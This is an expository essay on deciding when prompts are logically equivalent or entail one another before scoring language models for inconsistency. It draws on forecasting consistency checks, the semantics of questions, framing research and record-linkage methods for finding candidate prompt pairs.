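# Deciding which prompts are logically equivalent before scoring a model for inconsistency

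## What a consistency test assumes about its prompts

A consistency test asks a language model two or more related questions and checks whether the answers can all be correct at once. Some failures are hard to dispute. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that LLaMA-2 70B answered "true" to both "Is an albatross an organism?" and "Is an albatross not an organism?"

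In other cases, equivalence is harder to judge. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) give two forecasting questions as an example of one question in two wordings. The first is whether "the share of Cavendish bananas in global exports" will fall below 50% by 2035. The second is whether "the Cavendish's contribution to worldwide banana exports" will drop under 50% before 2035. If a model answers 90% to the first and 30% to the second, it may be inconsistent, because the wording changed its forecast of a single event, or the questions may differ in meaning. Taken literally, the first could be about all the world's exports, of which bananas are a small part, and "by 2035" can include 2035 itself, which "before 2035" excludes. Most readers would probably treat the two as the same question, but somebody has to decide that they are the same before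 counting the gap between the answers against the model.

Consistency tests are attractive because they need no answer key. Accuracy tests do, and often nobody has the right answers, because the event hasn't happened yet or the model plays chess better than anyone who could check its moves. In another example from Fluri and colleagues, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it gives a lower number, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, and one could know this in 2023 without waiting for the tournament, though not which forecast was wrong. The same paper tests the chess engine Leela Chess Zero on positions without pawns or castling, where rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change the game. On a scale from −1 to 1, Leela's evaluations of equivalent positions differed by more than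 0.05 in 20.2% of 200,000 cases, and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%.

A model can be consistent without being accurate. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (Imel and Qi, 2026) points out that a forecaster answering 50% to everything never contradicts itself about an event and its opposite. A violation can show that at least one answer in a set is wrong, but only if the questions are logically related in the way the test assumes.

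### A relation between prompts, a constraint on answers

Write F(x) for the model's answer to prompt x. A consistency check then has two parts, a relation R between prompts and a constraint S on the answers, and it takes the form

R(x₁, …, xₙ) ⟹ S(F(x₁), …, F(xₙ)).

A violation is a set of answers that breaks S. This kind of test is older than language models. Software engineers use "metamorphic testing" to compare several runs of a program when they don't know what any single run should return.

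Answers that violate S, the expected relation between answers, show an error only if the prompts are related by R. When R holds, correct answers satisfy S, so answers that break S cannot all be correct. If R does not hold, the model may break S even though it answered every question correctly. Fluri and colleagues therefore mainly used relations that always hold, preferring a few real violations to a larger number of doubtful ones. For their paraphrase check, they had GPT-4 reword 104 forecasting questions and removed bad rewordings by hand. They still conceded that some of the remaining pairs might plausibly describe different events.

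### How the forecasting pipeline works

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) automated the method in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. Their pipeline starts from base questions, each with a title, a body that defines what counts as a yes, and a resolution date. They took 242 usable questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, generated 2,621 from news articles, and had a model write 1,000 more that resolve by 2028.

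GPT-4o then turns the base questions into tuples, which are sets of questions that should satisfy a given relation R. From a question P, it might write the negation "not P", a paraphrase, or a consequence of P. Another call to GPT-4o rejects tuples that do not fit. The prompt for consequences includes worked examples of what to reject. For example, "At least 50 percent of the world's population will live in Asia by 2050" does not imply "Asia will have at least 3 billion residents", because the step needs a figure for world population that neither question supplies. The claim that R holds therefore depends on GPT-4o both to write the tuple and to check it.

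The forecaster under test sees each question in a separate query and returns a probability. For three of the ten checks the constraints are:

- paraphrase: F(P) = F(Q), where P and Q are equivalent prompts, meaning that their correct answers must agree in every possible situation, given stated background assumptions;
- negation: F(P) + F(not P) = 1;
- consequence: F(P) ≤ F(Q), where P entails Q, meaning that whenever P is true, Q is true as well.

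Last comes a violation score. Paleka and colleagues treat the forecasts as prices and ask how much a trader could be sure of winning against them. The trader deals with a market maker who pays log p′ − log p for moving the price of a statement from p to p′ if the statement turns out true, and log(1 − p′) − log(1 − p) if it turns out false. For a negation pair, the trader's best guaranteed profit is

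V = −2 log( √[F(P)(1 − F(not P))] + √[(1 − F(P)) F(not P)] ).

The score is zero exactly when the two forecasts add up to one. If the forecasts are 0.5 for P and 0.6 for not P, the trader moves the prices to about 0.45 and 0.55 and gains roughly 0.01 whichever way P turns out. The score grows faster near the ends of the scale. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of one by 0.1, but they score 0.057.

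A tuple fails when V reaches 0.01, a threshold that Paleka and colleagues say is a choice. It corresponds to giving the Republican and Democratic parties a combined 110% chance of winning a presidential election, and it allows for a forecaster whose answers vary between 48% and 50% from one run to the next. By this standard, OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed 58% of the negation tuples built from the forecasting sites, 56% of the paraphrase tuples and 27% of the consequence tuples.

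The trader's profit is guaranteed only if the two questions are logically related in the way the test assumes. Suppose the second question is not quite the negation of the first, and both resolve yes. The trader who moved the prices to 0.45 and 0.55 then loses about 0.19. The formula still returns 0.01 because its only inputs are the two forecasts, so it can't account for the possibility that R fails.

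Later work has reused this method, and some of it has tightened the relation. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reuses it to test a small model on the tuples that resolve by 2028, before and after training the model to forecast. Arbitrage violations fell by 15% overall, but the negation score got worse, from 0.043 to 0.063. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) makes the trader's profit part of the training objective. A wrong pair would then spoil the measurement and also train the model towards a constraint that correct answers need not meet.

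In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) choose events whose relations follow from arithmetic, so nobody has to judge whether "below −1" and "not below −1" are opposites. They divide a stock's next-day return into four ranges and ask for the probability of every combination of ranges, fourteen events in all. Across fifteen models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the sure profit per unit staked ran from 0.002 to 0.199, so forecasts are still inconsistent when the relations between events are beyond dispute. However, this method limits the test to a narrow kind of question.

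Imel and Qi used both real and artificial claims in one study. They negated 48 real fact-checking claims, but some of the negations also changed the tense or modality (for example, from "will" to "may"). They also built 24 small artificial worlds with two possible outcomes each, such as a red token or a blue one, and used a program to check that exactly one of the two descriptions had to be true. All three small models they tested on these worlds gave the two descriptions probabilities that did not add up to one. This result is stronger evidence of inconsistency than the result on the real claims, because imprecise negation cannot explain it.

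### Made pairs and found pairs

In all the pairs so far, someone takes a prompt and writes a partner for it. An evaluator can also search an existing pool, such as the questions on two forecasting sites or a log of user prompts, for pairs that already have the logical relation being tested.

Making a pair gives some control over R but does not guarantee it. Raj, Rosati and Majumdar (2022), in *Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency*, generated 8,956 paraphrases of questions from the TruthfulQA benchmark. They ranked these with a paraphrase classifier, kept the top six, and then removed by hand those that did not ask the same thing, which left 3,962. The cap of six may also have removed some good paraphrases, so the drop is not an error rate. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, reword only the instruction and leave the item under it unchanged.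 Their 880 items therefore depend on forty pairs of instructions, few enough for a reader to go through. Automatic checks confirm that both instructions in a pair allow the same answers and point in the same direction. No independent rater scored whether they ask for the same judgement, and the paper calls this a "construct assumption".

Found pairs carry a different risk, because two people wrote the prompts independently and for their own purposes. Paleka and colleagues show a sample record titled "Will SpaceX land people on Mars before 2030?", but its body counts any landing up to December 31, 2030. A search that compares titles would pair it with a question that closes at the start of 2030, even though a forecaster would be right to give the two questions different probabilities.

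Either way, someone ends up deciding which pairs to use. A link is a decision to treat two prompts as equivalent, or as standing in another stated relation. It can go wrong in two directions. A false link is a linked pair that does not stand in the assumed relation, and a missed link is a pair that does stand in it but was left out. Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 candidate pairs:

| | In the relation | Not in the relation | Total |
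|---|---|---|---|
| Linked | 150 | 30 (false links) | 180 |
| Not linked | 50 (missed links) | 770 | 820 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Link precision, p, is the share of linked pairs that are truly in the relation, here 150/180, or 0.83. Link recall, r, is the share of true candidate pairs that the evaluator linked, here 150/200, or 0.75. For made pairs, the missed links are the good rewordings that a strict filter discards. Recall counts only candidates, so the table leaves out any pair that nobody wrote or retrieved.

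A consistency test usually reports measured inconsistency, D, which is the share of linked pairs on which the model's answers break the constraint. D is calculated only from the top row. The 30 false links count toward its denominator and can add violations to its numerator, while the 50 missed links have no effect on it.

### Where an apparent violation can come from

A broken constraint may reflect a real inconsistency in the model. It may also come from a pair of prompts that lack the logical relationship the test assumes, a mistake in comparing the answers, or rerun noise, which is disagreement between repeated answers to the same prompt.

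The first version of *JudgeSense*, a benchmark for models that grade other models' text, treated prompts as equivalent when they were not. One instruction reversed the meaning of the answers, so a judge with a stable opinion had to give opposite labels to the two wordings. This raised measured disagreement for every judge in the study. That version had other faults too, and Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew it after review.

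Even when the prompts are equivalent, a consistency test can go wrong in how it compares the answers. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, gave Gemma-2 the ARC-Challenge science questions under twelve prompt templates. When they scored the model by the probability it gave each answer option, its accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When a second model judged whether the written answers matched the key, the standard deviation was 0.005. Most of the apparent sensitivity to wording therefore came from the scoring. The study measured accuracy rather than agreement between pairs of answers, but scoring can distort consistency results in the same way. Forecasts largely avoid this problem because two probabilities are easy to compare. Free-text answers are harder to compare, and Raj and colleagues warn that any error in the function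 that compares them carries directly into the consistency score.

Random variation between reruns can produce violations even when a model has no lasting inconsistency. Imel and Qi give an example in which a model's reports on a claim and its opposite each come out as 0.2 or 0.8 at random. The averages of the two reports add up to one, but in half of all single draws the sum is off by 0.6.

Asking a model the identical question again shows how much of its inconsistency is random noise. In three studies that did this, noise accounted for the smaller part. Fluri and colleagues did so four times per question and found that randomness accounted for less than 20% of their strong violations, those with a gap above 0.2. For the model that Andrews and Sarkar studied most closely, 95% of answers were the same in all five runs. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), a study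 of models that score robots' progress on a task, reports an average standard deviation of 0.09 across repeated calls and 0.52 across paraphrases.

Noise in a judge's ratings is harder to subtract than to measure. Bellibatlu and colleagues subtract a judge's agreement with itself on one wording from its agreement across two wordings. When rating summaries for coherence, Claude Haiku agreed with itself 99.8% of the time on the identical prompt and 79.2% across wordings, a clear drop. DeepSeek V4 Flash went from 67.0% to 61.6%. The smaller drop makes DeepSeek look steadier, but its agreement was already much lower on the identical prompt. The researchers do not interpret any result where that agreement is below 90%.

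Rerunning the prompts doesn't show whether a pair is equivalent. If two prompts ask different questions with different correct answers, a model that always answers both correctly will give consistent answers to each prompt and different answers across the pair. A model that is sensitive to wording can produce the same pattern. A paraphrase baseline can't establish equivalence either. *Compared to What?* (2026) tests whether targeted changes to medical cases alter a model's answers. Of 14 effects that stood out from rerun noise, 12 were no longer distinguishable when compared with the effects of ordinary paraphrasing. This is a useful control for wording, but it assumes that the paraphrases mean the same as the originals, which someone has to check by examining the prompts.

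## What counts as equivalence or entailment between prompts

An evaluator comparing two prompts needs a criterion for equivalence, and for statements there is a standard one. Sher and McKenzie's *Framing Effects and Rationality* defines two statements as logically equivalent if the truth of each entails the truth of the other. "20% of patients die within five years" and "80% of patients survive for five years" are equivalent because no situation makes one true and the other false. Both entail "Most patients survive for five years," but that statement entails neither of them, so it is not equivalent to either.

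Questions are neither true nor false, so this definition doesn't apply to them directly. It has to go through their answers.

### Questions as divisions of the possibilities

Groenendijk and Stokhof (1984), in *On the Semantics of Questions and the Pragmatics of Answers*, treat a question as a partition, which is a division of all possible situations into groups that don't overlap and leave nothing out. Each group corresponds to one complete answer. For a yes/no question about a statement φ, two situations i and j fall into the same group exactly when φ has the same truth value in both:

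i ~ j ⟺ φ(i) = φ(j).

This gives two groups, one for yes and one for no. "Who of John, Bill and Mary will go to the party?" gives eight groups, one for each possible guest list.

A question divides possible situations into groups, one for each complete answer. Two questions are equivalent if they produce the same groups. One question entails another if each of its groups lies inside a group of the other, so that any complete answer to the first also settles the second. For example, "Who walks in the garden?" entails "Does Mary walk in the garden?", because a complete list of who walks there either includes Mary or doesn't.

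On this account, a yes/no question is equivalent to its own negation. "Will the bill pass?" and "Will the bill fail to pass?" produce the same two groups, and anyone who knows the answer to one knows the answer to the other. But "yes" picks out one group in reply to the first question and the other group in reply to the second. Groenendijk and Stokhof (1990), in *Partitioning Logical Space*, show that asking who will go to the party is likewise equivalent to asking who will not go, yet the reply "John and Mary" names the people who will go in the first case and the people who won't in the second. They conclude that a full theory needs both the partition and an account of what a short answer means after a particular question.

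Models in consistency tests usually give short answers, such as a label or a probability of yes, so equivalent prompts must divide the possible situations into the same groups and also attach "yes" to the same group. An evaluator who pairs a question with its negation because both concern the same fact, and then requires equal answers, will penalise a model for being right. The reversed instruction in the first version of *JudgeSense* had this effect.

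Entailment between questions is also a poor guide to entailment between yes/no prompts. If two questions each have two groups, and each group of the first lies inside a group of the second, the groups must be identical. Entailment in this sense between genuine yes/no questions is therefore just equivalence. The useful one-way relation is between the statements that "yes" answers would assert.

In *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price in Prediction Markets*, Gebele and Matthes (2026) compare prediction-market contracts, which people trade and which pay out if an event happens. They give each contract a "YES-region", the set of outcomes in which it resolves yes. Two contracts are equivalent if their regions are identical, and one is a subset of the other if its region lies strictly inside the other's. They call every other pair independent. Taken literally, that label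 would cover a contract and its exact opposite, although they treat sets of contracts that are mutually exclusive and cover all outcomes as a separate case.

Both definitions are too broad for mathematics. A mathematical truth holds in every possible situation, so all such truths are equivalent. *Information Flow and Impossible Situations* (Sequoiah-Grayson, 2006) describes a related result in the classical theory of semantic information, which assigns no information to logical truths. Under both definitions, "Is 91 divisible by 7?" and "Are there infinitely many primes?" are therefore equivalent. A model that answers yes to one and no to the other has made a mistake, but the mistake comes from a gap in its mathematics, not from the wording. An evaluator who wants to measure sensitivity to wording needs a narrower relation for mathematical prompts.

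Conditional questions cause a different problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* gives the example "If Ann is coming, will Bill come as well?" If Ann stays at home, it is unclear which complete answer is true, and therefore how to draw the groups. Ciardelli (2017), in *Question Meaning = Resolution Conditions*, defends a newer account that defines a question by what would resolve it. An evaluator can avoid the difficulty by stating in the prompt what happens when the condition fails, for example that the question becomes void.

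### Five prompts about one rate decision

Take five prompts about a central bank's policy rate, the interest rate that the bank sets:

- A: Will the central bank raise its policy rate at its June 2027 meeting?
- B: When the central bank meets in June 2027, will it increase its policy rate?
- C: Will the central bank raise its policy rate by at least half a percentage point at its June 2027 meeting?
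- D: Will the central bank hold or cut its policy rate at its June 2027 meeting?
- E: Will the central bank raise its policy rate by the end of June 2027?

As before, F(A) is the model's forecast for A.

| Pair | Relation | Assumptions | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Equivalent | Same bank and rate; only one meeting in June | F(A) = F(B) |
| A and C | C entails A | Same bank, rate and meeting | F(C) ≤ F(A) |
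| A and D | Opposites | The meeting takes place and produces one decision on one rate | F(A) + F(D) = 1 |
| A and E | A entails E | The bank announces its decision by June 30; E counts any rise up to then | F(A) ≤ F(E) |

The entailment from C to A needs the least support, because a rise of half a point is a rise. A does not entail C, because a quarter-point rise makes A true and C false. A model that gives A 60% and C 15% may be right about both, but an evaluator who treated them as equivalent would record a gap of 45 percentage points.

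D is the negation of A only if the meeting takes place. Philosophers call such a condition a presupposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "Was there a quorum at the meeting?", which presupposes that there was a meeting. Replying "The meeting did not take place" corrects the question without answering yes or no. If the June meeting never happens, A and D may likewise have no correct answer, or the rules may say that both resolve no. If the questions become void, a forecaster should assume that the meeting happens, and the two probabilities should add up to one. If both resolve no, the probabilities should add up to one minus the chance that there is no meeting.

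Suppose there is a 10% chance that the bank doesn't meet, and a 40% chance of a rise if it does. The correct forecasts are then 0.36 for A and 0.54 for D. These forecasts get about 0.0104 on the trader's score that Paleka and colleagues use for negation pairs, just over their threshold of 0.01, so a perfect forecaster would fail the test.

D is also ambiguous. The encyclopedia points out that "Does Jones live in Italy, in Spain, or in Germany?" can be a yes/no question or a request to pick a country. Similarly, someone could read "Will it hold or cut?" as asking which one the bank will do, and answer "hold". Asking for the probability that the bank will either hold or cut removes that reading.

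E has two readings that are harder to notice. It could mean that the bank will raise the rate at least once before July, or that the rate will be higher at the end of June than it is today. Suppose the bank cuts by half a point in April and raises by a quarter point in June. A is then true, but E is true only on the first reading, so A does not entail E on the second. Unless the prompt makes clear which reading is meant, the evaluator should apply the constraint only if it holds on every reasonable reading.

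The five prompts make ten pairs, and under the assumptions in the table every pair carries some constraint, even D and E. If the meeting takes place, the bank either raises the rate in June, which makes E true, or doesn't, which makes D true, so F(D) + F(E) must be at least one. But only A and B are equivalent. Prompts can share a topic, most of their words and a strict logical relation and still have different correct answers.

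### Conditions that the wording leaves out

Prompts A to E state most of their conditions openly, but the conditions of real questions are often in the detailed rules. Gebele and Matthes compare two contracts on the highest temperature in New York City, one from the exchange Kalshi and one from the exchange Polymarket. Kalshi settles its contract with readings from the weather station in Central Park, while Polymarket uses readings from LaGuardia Airport, which are often different. If the high is 84°F in the park and 86°F at the airport, a question about reaching 85°F resolves no on Kalshi and yes on Polymarket. A forecaster who knows both stations should give the two questions different probabilities.

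The wording barely hints at this. "Which party will win the Senate?" and "Senate control after the 2024 election?" look less alike than the temperature questions, yet Gebele and Matthes treat them as the same proposition. Both their human annotator and their matching system misclassified the temperature pair. Gebele and Matthes found the error by checking contracts labelled equivalent against the stated rules and, where possible, the actual outcomes. It was the only exception they observed. Checking outcomes reveals such a difference only when it changes the result. If both stations recorded 90°F, both readings would settle the 85°F question the same way.

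Gebele and Matthes sort such conditions by the source that decides the outcome, the exact cutoff time, and the rules for exceptions such as disputes or cancelled events. Names and descriptions can also add unstated conditions. A question about "the bank's governor" and a question that names the present governor are the same only while that person stays in office. Groenendijk and Stokhof note more generally that a name and a description are not equivalent in meaning, but can work as equivalents for someone who knows whom the description fits.

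### Assumptions from outside the prompts

Some relations hold only because of facts that neither prompt mentions. Gebele and Matthes list "Trump receives at least 300 Electoral College votes" as a subset of Trump winning the 2024 election, which depends on the rule that 270 votes are enough to win. They also treat a win for J.D. Vance in 2028 as a subset of a Republican win, and describe buying "yes" on the Republican and "no" on Vance as a trade that pays out whatever happens. That holds only if Vance runs as a Republican. If he won as an independent, both positions would be worthless.

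Groenendijk and Stokhof represent such assumptions with a set J, which contains the situations that fit what someone already knows. A question then divides J instead of the set of all situations. Suppose A and D both resolve no if the meeting doesn't take place. They divide the set of all situations differently, because A groups "no meeting" with holds and cuts, while D groups it with rises. If J excludes the situations without a meeting, A and D divide J in the same way.

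Shrinking J preserves existing equivalences and can create new ones. If an evaluator assumes that the bank moves only in half-point steps, C becomes equivalent to A. If J shrinks to a single situation, each question has only one possible answer, and any two questions with the same answer are equivalent. Enough assumptions can therefore make almost any pair equivalent. Either the prompt must state the assumptions or the model must share them. A model that assumes quarter-point moves is right to answer A and C differently, even if the evaluator assumed half-point steps.

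The same issue is sharper for contested theories. The researcher Caspar Oesterheld wants to use consistency to train and evaluate models on philosophy, which has no agreed answer key. One of Oesterheld's examples is Newcomb's problem. An open box holds $1,000. A closed box holds $1,000,000 if a predictor predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. You can take the closed box alone ("one-boxing") or take both. Under evidential decision theory, you should choose the act with the best expected result, treating the act itself as evidence about what the predictor did. Oesterheld assumes that this theory implies one-boxing. If that's right, a model should be at least as confident in one-boxing as it is in the theory.

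A model can satisfy this constraint while rejecting evidential decision theory, because the constraint depends on the implication, not on whether the theory is correct. Oesterheld argues that people are often confident about relations of this kind even when they disagree about the answers. That seems fair for this pair, but the implication still depends on how reliable the predictor is. If the predictor is right with probability p, one-boxing has an expected value of p × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes has an expected value of (1 − p) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. The theory therefore recommends one-boxing only when p is above 0.5005. If a prompt omits the predictor's reliability, we can't tell whether the implication holds.

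For other pairs, people will disagree about whether the implication holds. If a model's answers break the constraint, they may conflict with the evaluator's premise rather than with each other. The evaluator can write the premise into the prompt, or report these pairs separately from pairs whose implication follows from logic alone.

### When equivalent wordings carry different information

Psychologists who study framing have found a problem even with pairs of prompts that really are equivalent.

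In the best-known framing experiment, from 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people for certain, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most of this group chose the first programme. Another group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would, and most of them chose the second. In simpler experiments, researchers describe a single thing in two ways. People rate ground beef more highly when it is called "75% lean" than "25% fat", and accept a medical treatment more readily when they read its survival rate rather than its death rate.

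Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people break description invariance, the basic rule of rational choice that equivalent descriptions should lead to the same decision. A paraphrase check tests whether a language model follows the same rule.

Sher and McKenzie (2006) argue in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* that logical equivalence is the wrong standard, because speakers don't choose their words at random. Two wordings are "information equivalent" only if the speaker's choice between them tells the listener nothing more that is relevant to the decision. Bayes' rule is enough to show how the choice can be evidence. Suppose half of all treatments work better than usual, and doctors quote the survival rate for 80% of the better treatments and 40% of the others, and the logically equivalent death rate for the rest. A patient who hears a survival rate should put the chance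 that the treatment is one of the better ones at 0.40/(0.40 + 0.20), or 67%. A patient who hears a death rate should put it at 0.10/(0.10 + 0.30), or 25%.

An experiment by Sher and McKenzie supports the idea that speakers behave this way. They gave people background on a research team that was either very impressive or very unimpressive, and asked them to describe its record to a manager. People were more likely to mention the successes of the strong team than those of the weak one. So a manager who gives more money to a team described by its successes, as participants in an earlier experiment did, may be drawing a sensible inference.

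This explanation works less well for the disease problem. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, acknowledge that the certain option and the gamble always come in the same frame, so one would have to explain why describing both in terms of lives saved favours one of them. Other researchers doubt that the two versions are equivalent, because "200 people will be saved" may mean at least 200. When Anton Kühberger added to the certain option that 400 people would not be saved, the effect disappeared. McKenzie and colleagues give this objection limited weight, partly because similar effects occur with gambles over money, where reading a sure amount as a minimum is implausible.

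Language models learn from text in which people chose their words for reasons, so wording can be evidence for a model as well as for a person. For example, *Negation, alternatives, and negative polar questions in American English* (AnderBois, 2016) observes that "Is it…?", "Is it not…?" and "Isn't it…?" seem to be the same question but suggest different things about what the speaker expects. A user who types "Isn't the bank going to raise rates in June?" probably has some reason to expect a rise, so a model with no recent news might reasonably raise its forecast a little. In an automated test, a script produced the wording, so it carries no information, but the model has no way to detect this.

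How much the wording matters depends on what the prompt asks. The speaker's attitude can't change the correct answer to whether the bank raised its rate at a past meeting. But if the prompt asks how good a treatment is compared with the alternatives and gives only one figure, the wording may be the only clue to how it compares. Forecasts fall somewhere in between, and the wording adds less when a long prompt already contains plenty of evidence.

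An evaluator can still require equal answers if the standard is explicit. The evaluator can tell the model that a program chose the wording at random and that the answer should depend only on the event. Alternatively, the evaluator can define the test as being about logical content only, because the people who use the answers need ones that don't change with phrasing. Unequal answers then show that the model failed to meet that standard, but they don't by themselves show that it is irrational.

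Kahneman suggested letting the person making the choice look at both versions and decide whether the differences justify different answers. He and Tversky believed that people who saw their own conflicting answers wanted to be consistent. The evidence for this is mixed. McKenzie and colleagues cite a 1993 study in which 69% of people who had shown the effect on the disease problem in one experiment, and 47% in another, said that the two versions should be treated alike. In their own experiment with ground beef, 45% of participants rated the two descriptions differently, but only 15% of all participants changed their ratings after seeing the descriptions side by side. An evaluator could ask a model to make the same judgement, but would then be measuring whether the model's answers fit its own judgement of equivalence, which may be poor.

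The wording of a logic puzzle can carry much less extra information. In *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a conclusion follows from a set of facts and rules. They rewrote the rules using standard equivalences of classical logic, such as replacing "not (P or Q)" with "not P and not Q", and left the facts and conclusion unchanged. Between 21.1% and 37.5% of answers changed, about 20 percentage points more than when the models saw the original puzzles twice. The premises alone determine the correct answer, so guesses about the speaker don't justify a different answer.

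Even here, equivalence depends on the choice of logic. One of Liu and colleagues' rewriting rules turns "if P, then Q" into "not P, or Q". Classical logic treats the two as equivalent, but many English speakers would not. "If the bank raises its rate, the moon will turn green" sounds false even if the bank doesn't raise its rate, but in that case "the bank won't raise its rate, or the moon will turn green" is true. Liu and colleagues also translate each rewritten formula back into English before giving it to the models. The formulas are equivalent in classical logic, but the English sentences are equivalent only if the translation is faithful.

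### Equivalence depends on the task

Whether two texts are interchangeable also depends on what the model has to do with them. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, tested three models with 36 kinds of rewriting across four tasks. Changing "The movie was great" to "The movie was superb" may correctly raise a sentiment score, because "superb" is stronger praise. But if the model only has to label the review positive or negative, both versions should get the same label. Equivalence is therefore a property of the whole prompt, including both the instruction and the text.

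For question answering, Cho and colleagues give "What's the tallest building?" and "What's the highest building?" as an example of a swap that preserves meaning. The two questions usually mean the same thing, but a hut on a mountain could be the highest building in a country without being the tallest.

They also collected 191 relations from earlier studies, and these show that the constraint can depend on the task. Adding capital letters to a question should not change the answer, but capitalizing the nouns and adjectives in a review should strengthen its sentiment. When the researchers checked 967 apparent violations by hand, 62% were real faults in the model. The most common cause of false alarms was a rewrite that changed the text too much or too little.

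Two prompts that aren't equivalent can still be useful with a weaker constraint. For example, an evaluator testing sentiment scores can keep a pair that replaces "great" with "superb" and require only that the score not drop.

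## Finding candidate pairs with record linkage

Once an evaluator knows which relation to test, they need to find pairs of prompts that satisfy it. A person can read all 4,950 pairs in a pool of 100 prompts, but a pool of 100,000 prompts has about five billion pairs. Judging one pair every second without a break would take a person almost 160 years.

Finding equivalent prompts resembles record linkage, which statisticians developed to identify entries in two files, such as a census and a tax register, that describe the same person when the files share no identity number. Computer scientists often call this task "entity matching" or "entity resolution". According to *A Primer on the Data Cleaning Pipeline* (2023), Newcombe and colleagues proposed one of the first algorithms in 1959, and Fellegi and Sunter turned it into a formal theory ten years later.

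The usual procedure starts with a fast filter that discards most pairs of records. A program then compares the records in each remaining pair field by field, for example on surname and year of birth, and combines the results into a score. It uses thresholds on the score to decide which pairs to link, and a person reviews the doubtful ones. Finally, the program groups the linked records into clusters.

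None of the studies discussed here applies this classical procedure directly to the prompts of a consistency test. The nearest work matches prediction-market contracts, using embeddings and language models instead of the classical score. The classical score is still worth working through because it shows a mistake that can also occur with the newer methods.

### Blocking

Blocking is a quick filter that sorts records into groups by a shared feature and compares only records in the same group. For prompts, the feature could be the subject, the topic or the deadline. If 100,000 prompts fell evenly into 1,000 subjects, each subject would have 100 prompts and 4,950 pairs. That makes about five million pairs in total, compared with about five billion without blocking.

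If blocking puts two equivalent prompts in different groups, no later step can match them. Dasylva, Goussanou and colleagues (2019) point out in *Revisiting the probabilistic method of record linkage* that these losses are hard to measure because the true pairs are hidden among an enormous number of discarded ones. Link recall, r, also excludes these losses if the evaluator counts only the pairs that survive blocking.

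Searching only among records that share a feature can raise or lower accuracy, depending on the feature. In *EnsembleLink*, Dasanaike (2026) matched the names of political parties in their own languages to English translations. Searching only within the right country raised accuracy from 84.3% to 92.6%, because parties in different countries often have the same name. But when matching election candidates to a voter file, searching only within the same surname lowered accuracy from 99.0% to 96.0%, because the same person's surname sometimes differed between the two files.

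Comparing only prompts with the same deadline risks missing logically related pairs. In *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025) looked for logically related markets on the exchange Polymarket and compared only those with the same topic and end date. This suited their purpose because they wanted markets about a single event. In a consistency test, the same restriction would remove every pair in which an event happening by one deadline entails that it happens by a later one, such as "by June 2027" and "by December 2027".

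Topic labels can also separate true pairs. Saguillo and colleagues checked 100 of their automatic labels and found 92 correct. If the errors were independent, both members of a pair would have the right label about 85% of the time. Probably fewer than 15% of pairs would be lost, because two similar questions tend to get the same wrong label. The lost pairs would mostly be those with very different wording, which matter most for testing sensitivity to wording.

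Dasylva and colleagues use two blocking rules to estimate how many true pairs blocking misses. Suppose the first rule keeps 80 true pairs, the second keeps 60, and 48 of these pairs are the same. The second rule keeps 48 of the first rule's 80 pairs, or 60%. If it also keeps 60% of all true pairs, its 60 pairs imply a total of 100. Together the rules keep 92, so they miss about eight. The estimate requires the rules to miss pairs independently, and Dasylva and colleagues note that such rules are usually unavailable. With prompts, a rule based on shared words and a rule based on similar embeddings would probably miss many of the same pairs, so the estimate of missed pairs would be too low.

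### Scoring a pair field by field

Fellegi and Sunter's theory starts from two probabilities for each field. For field i, mᵢ is the probability that two matching records agree on it, and uᵢ is the probability that two non-matching records do. Two records of the same person nearly always give the same year of birth, while records of different people seldom do, so m is high for that field and u is low.

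Let γ stand for the whole pattern of agreements and disagreements between two records, M for "the records match" and U for "they do not". Bayes' rule gives the odds of a match:

P(M | γ) / P(U | γ) = [P(M) / P(U)] × [P(γ | M) / P(γ | U)].

The first factor on the right is the prior odds, before anyone compares the fields. The second is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often this pattern occurs among matches than among other pairs. With ten fields there are 1,024 possible patterns, too many to estimate one by one in most data. The standard model therefore assumes conditional independence: once we know whether two records match, agreement on one field tells us nothing about agreement on another. The likelihood ratio is then a product with one factor per field, as Briscolini, Di Consiglio and colleagues (2017), in *New Methods for Small Area Estimation with Linkage Uncertainty*,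 write it out. Taking logarithms to base 2 turns the product into a sum of weights:

- if the records agree on field i, wᵢ = log₂(mᵢ / uᵢ);
- if they disagree, wᵢ = log₂((1 − mᵢ) / (1 − uᵢ)).

Each point of weight doubles the odds of a match, and each negative point halves them. Programs can estimate m and u without labelled pairs, usually with an algorithm called expectation-maximisation. It estimates how likely each pair is to match, recalculates m and u from those estimates, and repeats until the values barely change.

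Fellegi and Sunter used two thresholds. A program links pairs above the upper one, rejects pairs below the lower one, and leaves those in between for a person to review. The Arizona Department of Health Services' *IWeb Administrator Guide* describes the same weights and three outcomes for finding duplicate records. *Scaling Bayesian Probabilistic Record Linkage with Post-Hoc Blocking* (2019) restates Fellegi and Sunter's main result, that their rule leaves as few pairs as possible undecided for given limits on the two kinds of error.

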